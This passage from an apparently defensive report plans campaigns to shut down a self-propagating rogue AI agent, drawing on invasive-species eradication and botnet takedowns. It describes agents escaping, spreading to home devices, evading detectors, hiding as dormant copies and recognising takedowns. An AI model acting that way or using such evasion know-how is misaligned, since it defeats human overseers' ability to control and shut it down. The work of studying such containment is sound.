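The decoy machines also miss attacks. Of the attacks in one booter's leaked records, they recorded 97% of those that used three common methods, but only 33% of all those of the general type they were designed to record. Most of the missing attacks used a method that the decoys rarely detected. If a takedown pushed customers towards that method, the data would show a fall in attacks even if the real number had not fallen.

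### Counting survivors that hide

Police had acted against Dyre, but Ife and colleagues found almost no Dyre downloads in their records, so they instead studied Upatre, the program that installed it. One explanation they suggest is that Dyre changed its files too quickly for antivirus software to keep up.

Their other results also depend on antivirus labels. They waited three to four years for security companies to identify as many files as possible. Even then, they could classify only 4.8% of the files as malicious or unwanted and 1.6% as harmless, which left over 93% unlabelled. Most of these were probably harmless, but a new variant that escaped detection would have been among them. Defenders would have even fewer labels during a campaign.

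Ecologists estimate the size of hidden animal populations by searching twice. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* animals, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Defenders could do the same with two ways of detecting instances, but the method assumes that all instances are equally easy to find.

After the first takedown in the original worked example, 495 ordinary and 80 stealthy instances survive. Suppose each of two independent scans finds 80% of the ordinary instances and 10% of the stealthy ones. Each scan then finds about 404 instances, and about 318 appear in both, which gives an estimated total of 514. The true total is 575, so the estimate leaves out about three-quarters of the stealthy survivors. Defenders would get a better estimate if at least one method could find stealthy instances as easily as ordinary ones.

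### What would reveal selection for evasion

To detect selection, researchers would need to count each variant before and after a takedown, then test the same takedown method on the survivors' descendants. They would also need to know when each new variant appeared and where it came from, to rule out the possibility that an operator redesigned it.

A survey can measure the strength of selection without finding every stealthy instance, as long as it misses the same proportion of them before and after the takedown. In the worked example, the takedown raises the true stealthy share from 1% to 14%. A survey that finds every ordinary instance but only one in five stealthy ones would show a rise from 0.2% to 3.1%. Both measured shares are far too low, but the odds of an instance being stealthy still increase by a factor of 16, as they do in the whole population.

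However, the samples must be large. With 100 instances in each, this survey would probably find no stealthy instances before the takedown and about three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger samples won't help if the survey can't detect the evasive variant at all.

None of these studies made such a comparison. Edwards measured spamming machines, Collier's and Vu's teams measured attacks and website traffic, and Nadji's team measured domain lookups. All of these measures can fall while every instance survives, as spam did after the McColo takedown. The comparison of Swedish counties that used different chlamydia tests is closer to the right design than any of the takedown studies.

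Ife and colleagues had the most suitable data, because their records include individual files and a score for how suspicious each one appeared. They found lower scores for Dorkbot's files than for those of Dridex or Upatre, but did not compare each family's scores before and after its takedown. Dorkbot replaced almost all its files every week, so a new file was not necessarily a new variant. Researchers making that comparison would have to group the files by shared code before they could tell whether a harder-to-detect variant had spread.

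## How to design a shutdown campaign

People who clear invasive animals from islands have the most experience of removing every member of a population. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley, 2023) cites a database of more than 1,550 eradication attempts, of which 1,081 succeeded. By contrast, when the Australian pest researchers Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien reviewed campaigns on continents in the mid-1990s, none had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate. The internet is more like a continent than an island, so planners should first ask whether eradication is possible.

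### The conditions for eradication

Bomford and O'Brien's *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* defines eradication as complete and permanent removal from a defined area by a fixed date. It lists six conditions for eradication. The first three are essential, and the others determine whether eradication is better than continuing control.

| Condition for eradicating a pest | Equivalent for a replicator |
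|---|---|
| Removal is faster than replacement at every population size | Defenders remove instances faster than the rest copy themselves, even when few are left |
| No animals enter from outside | No instance returns from a backup, an uncleaned network or an operator |
| Every animal able to breed is at risk | Every instance able to copy itself is within reach of some measure |
| People can detect the animals when they are rare | Defenders can detect the last few instances |
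| Eradication has a better ratio of benefits to costs than control | Ending the outbreak is worth the extra cost over limiting its harm |
| Society and the law allow it | Owners cooperate, or courts let defenders act without them |

The first condition is hard to meet because the effort needed to find each animal rises steeply as the population shrinks. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers only 2,943 hectares, removing the last feral goat took 1,000 hunter-days. During 12 years of annual culls, surviving goats learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and the recovering vegetation gave them enough food to double their birth rate. Hunters then had to remove twice the proportion of goats to keep the population falling. After repeated partial takedowns, surviving agents could likewise learn to evade removal and replicate faster because they have less competition for resources (competitive release).

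If each instance makes 0.2 copies of itself a day, as in the earlier models, defenders have to remove instances within five days on average, even when only one is left on a large network. Many organisations take longer than that to notice an intruder, so a campaign will usually also have to slow the copying by patching machines or cutting connections.

The second condition depends on how far a pest travels. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, which breed quickly but spread slowly, but failed to eradicate mink, which breed more slowly but spread much further. Three species can't prove a rule, but the comparison suggests that defenders should try to limit where an agent's copies can go as well as how fast they appear.

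Selection threatens the third condition. Bomford and O'Brien explain that if animals inherit a fear of traps, trapping never puts some of them at risk. Stealthy instances are likewise never at risk if every shutdown measure relies on detecting activity.

An agent that needs datacentre hardware may meet all these conditions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down an AI system in datacentres is technically fairly straightforward, but leaves open whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. Legal authority could also be missing. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), once agents replicate across many organisations, no party can enforce a shutdown on all of them.

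### Map the population before acting

Before removing any instances, defenders should find out what all the instances depend on and how they differ. The evidence for this step comes mainly from takedowns that failed because defenders missed domains or backup channels.

Defenders can also test the planned measure on captured instances running on an isolated network. This will reveal common forms of evasion but probably not rare ones. If 1 instance in 1,000 can evade the measure, a test on 100 instances has a 90% chance of including no evaders. Defenders would need to test about 3,000 instances to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

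They should also establish whether anyone is still operating the replicator, because an operator can redesign it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need.

The population keeps growing while it is being mapped. According to Botconf's *Unplugging PlugX*, the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address that controlled the PlugX worm in September 2023. French police had control of the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News, and American authorities obtained their first warrant to delete the worm that August. Eleven months of preparation would be too long for an agent that doubles every few days, so much of the work, such as building test networks and agreeing who may act, has to happen before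 an outbreak.

### Prefer measures that affect every instance alike

The best measures take away something that all instances need, such as hardware that can run the model or the security flaw through which copies enter. These measures change the mix of variants less than scanning for one visible trait, which favors variants without that trait, just as medical tests that looked for a single target favored pathogens that lacked it.

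Defenders recently used a shared dependency against Sality, the peer-to-peer botnet whose system of rating neighbours had made it hard to disrupt. Sality had infected more than 11 million devices in 23 years. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike, working with police, attacked the list that infected machines used to find one another, while authorities seized the botnet's domains. The operator permanently lost access to the infected machines, according to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026), but the machines still need cleaning. An AI agent that takes no orders could survive the loss of such a list, so defenders would have to attack the hardware it runs on or the way it gets into machines.

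*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system might depend on, roughly in increasing order of the damage a shutdown would cause: datacentres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. Cutting off a few computing clusters might be tolerable, but shutting down power could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve a power shutdown for cases in which humanity was about to lose control of its future. Even the milder measures work only if the authorities can reach the infrastructure the agent runs on, and they may not be able to if the agent has spread to home devices.

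Measures that affect all instances of a replicator alike may also affect legitimate software. Britain's muskrat campaign trapped seven other animals, including otters and water voles, for every muskrat. If a company switched off all its GPU machines to stop a worm, it would also stop its own work on them. Defenders have to weigh this collateral damage against the selection for evasion that a more precise measure would cause.

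### Combine independent measures and reserve one detector

Some instances will survive even a good measure, so defenders should apply a second measure at the same time. This helps only if the two fail for different reasons. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, a combination of traps, poison and specially trained dogs eradicated possums because it put every possum at risk.

Planners can list everything each measure needs to work and look for weaknesses the measures share, such as a need for the owner's consent. Preparing a second measure at full strength takes time and money, but weak combinations did poorly in several of the herbicide and drug experiments.

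Defenders should keep at least one detector out of the removal work. If they remove everything their detectors find, those detectors will eventually find nothing, even if some instances remain.

The campaign against feral cats on San Nicolas Island, California, had a separate check of this kind, because cameras and searches for tracks and other signs could detect cats without removing them. The team removed 57 cats between June 2009 and April 2010, mostly by trapping. In *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010) calculated from the project's records that one to four cats probably remained, most likely one. The team then found and removed two more.

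If defenders hold a detector in reserve and ignore the instances that only it can find, those instances keep running. Defenders could reduce this problem by using the detector on a small random sample of machines. If they scan 2% of machines and remove whatever the detector finds there, the odds that an instance can evade that detector rise by only about 2% per round. They still get an estimate for the whole population, although a small sample will be of little use once instances are rare.

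### Strike again, differently, while numbers are low

Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, advises that some pests require a series of attacks, often with a change of method to remove the last animals. Hunters find the last goats using "Judas goats", which wear radio collars and join the remaining herd. The method doesn't work for feral pigs, which are less sociable. Defenders can similarly find bots in a peer-to-peer botnet by adding fake members to it, but this is less effective against bots that have little contact with others.

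As with the two-strike approach to cancer, the second strike has to be ready before the first, so defenders need funding that lasts after the campaign seems to have succeeded. Bomford and O'Brien quote the ecologist John Parkes, who warned managers that if the aim is eradication, "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure". *Feral ungulates successes and future directions* (2026) reviewed 54 campaigns against feral pigs, goats and other hoofed animals, of which 32 reported success. The campaigns lasted 61 months on average, and secure funding and preventing the population from recovering or returning mattered most.

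### Close the routes of return

Before a campaign ends, defenders have to deal with stored copies, unpatched machines, stolen passwords and any surviving operator. PlugX, for example, is also stored on USB drives. According to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*, a remote command can clean a drive only while it is plugged into an infected machine, and the command can't reach offline machines.

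Operators can also return by infecting different machines. In January 2024, an American operation neutralised a network of hundreds of routers controlled by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the Justice Department. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had cleaned another set of routers, in more than 23 states, that a GRU unit had taken over. The FBI's commands also closed the original way in, which protects those routers from the same attack but can't stop the GRU from breaking into others.

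An AI agent might return after a shutdown even if no operator restarts it. Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies left on home devices could restart once defenders reconnected the networks. If defenders lifted restrictions before removing these copies, they would have to start over. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until defenders have checked them. Reconnecting one small network at a time would also limit the damage if a copy remained.

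Keeping an area clear can cost nearly as much each year as clearing it did. At Yathong Nature Reserve in Australia, the initial baiting cost $18,000 and seemed to remove all the resident foxes. Baiting around the edges to keep other foxes out then cost about $16,000 a year.

### Whether to act now or prepare

Suppose a self-propagating agent has 10,000 instances, and that number doubles every three days. Defenders have one shutdown measure ready, and 1 instance in 1,000 evades it. They will have a second, equally effective measure in nine days.

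If defenders use the first measure now, about ten evaders remain. If they wait nine days, the population grows to 80,000, and they can apply both measures at once. The expected number of instances that evade both is 0.08 if the measures are independent, but 8 if a tenth of the instances that evade one measure also evade the other.

Defenders could also use the first measure now and the second on day nine. The ten survivors would grow to about 80 by then, so the second measure would leave the same 0.08 or 8 instances. The table gives harm in instance-days (one instance running for one day).

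| Plan | Harm in the first nine days | Expected evaders left, independent measures | Expected evaders left, a tenth overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measure now, nothing later | 300 instance-days | 10 | 10 |
| Wait nine days, then use both | 303,000 instance-days | 0.08 | 8 |
| First measure now, second on day nine | 300 instance-days | 0.08 | 8 |

On these figures, waiting does a thousand times as much harm as striking twice and leaves no fewer evaders. Waiting makes sense only if the early strike might undermine the second measure, for example by alerting an operator or letting the surviving agents learn how defenders find them.

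Suppose there is a 10% chance that an early strike would make the second measure useless. Waiting avoids that risk but adds about 300,000 instance-days of harm. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a failed campaign would add more than about 3 million instance-days, equivalent to 80,000 instances running for 38 days. A serious replicator could easily exceed that. If the risk is only 1%, the same 80,000 instances would have to run for over a year to justify waiting, so the case for it is much weaker.

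If the measures overlap, waiting helps very little. With eight expected evaders, each with a 50% chance of founding a lasting line, the campaign fails about 98% of the time under either plan. Defenders would do better to look for a more independent measure. A long wait also cancels the advantage of combining measures. After 20 days of unchecked growth, the population would reach a million, and defenders would expect one instance to evade even two independent measures.

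Defenders can make waiting safer by blocking connections between machines. If this stopped all copying for nine days, the population would stay at 10,000, the harm would fall to 90,000 instance-days, and the expected number of instances that evade both measures would be 0.01. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends containing an agent before trying to remove it. But cutting connections disrupts legitimate users, and agents may recognise it as the start of a takedown.

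A fast partial takedown is right when the instances are doing severe harm, such as disabling hospitals, or when the takedown would reveal little that could help them or an operator. It is also right when an agent has only just escaped and still depends on a few known machines. If no second measure is coming, a takedown may still be worthwhile for the time it gains. In this example, the ten survivors would take about 30 days to return to 10,000, but the first measure would then be useless against nearly all of them.

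The example assumes that defenders know the evasion rates and the doubling time. In a real outbreak, they would have to estimate both. The comparison between the three plans is more reliable than the exact figures, because the same uncertain rates apply to each plan.

### Deciding that the campaign is over

Managers of pest campaigns have often relied on rules of thumb, such as declaring success after two years without detecting an animal. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley recommend calculating the probability that none remains.

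Suppose each sweep of a network has a 0.3 chance of finding a survivor if there is one. The chance that *n* independent sweeps all miss it is 0.7ⁿ, which is 5.8% for eight sweeps and 4.0% for nine, so it takes nine clean sweeps to bring that chance below 5%.

This is the chance of missing a survivor that exists, not the chance that one exists. The second also depends on how likely the campaign was to succeed. If *P* is the probability, before the sweeps, that no instance remained, and *m* is the chance that all the sweeps would miss a survivor, the probability that none remains after clean sweeps is

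*P*/[*P* + (1 − *P*)*m*]

| Probability of success before the sweeps | Clean sweeps needed for 95% confidence | Clean sweeps needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 20 |
| 50% | 9 | 13 |
| 90% | 3 | 7 |

A campaign known to miss some machines therefore needs many more sweeps than one that reaches every machine. Planners will often have to guess the starting probability, and 10% may be too high for a first attempt against a widespread replicator.

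Defenders also need to be more confident about each network than they want to be about all of them together. If they clear ten networks and are 95% sure that each is clear, the probability that all ten are clear is only about 60%. To be 95% sure of all ten, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of each.

The calculation also assumes that the sweeps can find any survivor. If there is a 10% chance that the detector can never find a particular survivor, nine sweeps would have a 14% chance of missing it, and no number of sweeps could reduce this below 10%. The problem is worse if the sweeps rely on the same signal as the removal work, so the final sweeps should use the reserve detector.

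Spacing out the sweeps helps if survivors are still copying themselves. Suppose one instance survives, the number of instances doubles every three days, and a sweep has a 0.3 chance of finding each instance. Four sweeps over nine days, when there are one, two, four and eight instances, would all fail to find any instance only 0.5% of the time. Nine sweeps on the first day would miss the lone survivor 4% of the time. Spacing gives no such benefit against a dormant copy, so defenders also need to search backups and machines that are switched off.

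Another approach is to stop when further searching would cost more than it saves by reducing the risk of wrongly declaring eradication. For San Nicolas Island, researchers calculated that 75 km of searching would minimise the combined cost of searching and a wrong declaration. After removing the last known cat in June 2010, the team searched 270 km and logged 3,294 camera-nights without finding another. A wrong declaration would do more damage with a fast-growing replicator than with cats on an island, so defenders should also err on the side of searching for longer.

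### When eradication is out of reach

Bomford and O'Brien conclude that if a campaign can't meet the conditions for eradication, continuing control is usually better than attempting eradication. They cite the ecologist Graeme Caughley's warning that most attempts had become "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting", with the population replacing whatever people removed. Partial takedowns of a self-propagating AI agent could end the same way.

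Re-entry is probably the strongest reason to choose control over eradication. Of California's 27 "successful" programmes to eradicate insects, 15 targeted the same species, the oriental fruit fly. If anyone can build a new replicator from freely available weights, removing every instance of the last one may help only briefly.

Continuing control of a replicator would mean limiting its spread and the harm it can do. Defenders could isolate hospitals and power companies, patch common flaws and keep large pools of computing power out of its reach. These measures affect noisy and quiet instances alike, so they should select for stealth less than repeated scans would. Unlike farmers who plant refuges, defenders don't need to deliberately spare any instances.

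This kind of containment costs money indefinitely, and the remaining instances keep doing some harm, so it is easiest to justify as a temporary measure or against a replicator that does little damage.

Gruetzemacher discusses a more speculative form of control proposed by Michael Vermeer of RAND, in which AI programs called "digital vermin" would quickly fill computing systems and leave fewer resources for a rogue AI. However, this would release a second replicator, and Vermeer is unsure whether it could compete with the rogue AI.

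### Cleaning other people's machines

Many instances would run on machines whose owners don't know the agents are there, so defenders need legal authority to remove them. In the United States, they usually get it through search warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that prosecutors once might have needed a separate warrant in each of the 94 federal court districts to act against a large botnet. Since 2016, one judge can authorise remote access to computers in other districts if the case involves illegal damage to computers in at least five districts.

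Officers generally have 14 days to carry out such a warrant and must make reasonable efforts to notify owners. Courts can delay the notice, generally for up to 30 days, so that operators don't find out and change their methods. These rules suit a single strike better than a long campaign. In the PlugX case, the Justice Department needed nine warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* reports that the FBI gave owners no advance notice, to keep the hackers from adjusting.

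The special rule also applies only to investigations of a particular computer crime. If an AI agent spread without anyone telling it to, prosecutors might have to persuade a judge that someone had committed that crime.

Recent removals by American authorities have been narrower than the eradication of a replicator would need to be.

| Operation | What the authorities cleaned | What they left |
|---|---|---|
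| Cyclops Blink, March 2022 | The devices that controlled the botnet | The thousands of devices they controlled, and the flaw that let the malware in |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Unplugged USB drives and offline machines |
| GRU routers, April 2026 | Hijacked routers in more than 23 states | Hijacked routers abroad |
| Gootloader, November 2026 | More than 100 servers | Infected computers whose owners had to act |

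If a shutdown campaign relies on owners to act, a replicator could copy itself again before they respond. For Cyclops Blink, the Justice Department told owners that they still had to fix the flaw themselves. Gootloader, which criminals used to sell ransomware groups access to infected computers, had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that Shadowserver worked with internet providers to identify infected systems and help notify their owners.

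Remotely removing software from private machines remains controversial. In 2021, the FBI deleted malware from computers running Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, after many owners failed to install a patch. According to Lawfare, the legal scholar James Dempsey said the government had "crossed a Rubicon" by entering the computers of people it didn't suspect of any crime.

To limit the risk of damage, the FBI tested its PlugX commands in advance and tested the 2026 router operation on the affected router models. Router owners could also undo the changes with a factory reset. It would be harder to test a shutdown of an AI agent that runs on many kinds of machine and sets up each copy differently. PlugX also had a built-in self-delete command, which defenders can't expect every replicator to have.

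American warrants don't determine what may be done to machines in other countries. For PlugX, Sekoia used "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's authorities decide whether to clean the machines on their own networks. In a week, Sekoia built a website where the authorities could choose the networks and start the removal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign sent 59,475 removal programs to 5,539 internet addresses, nearly 11 per address. Several machines may have shared an address, or USB drives may have reinfected cleaned machines.

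This arrangement respects national laws, but a country that refuses or delays can become an unintended refuge from which a replicator reinfects the others. Countries that act on different dates also lose the advantage of surprise. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that governments agree in advance on procedures for shutting down systems in several countries at once.
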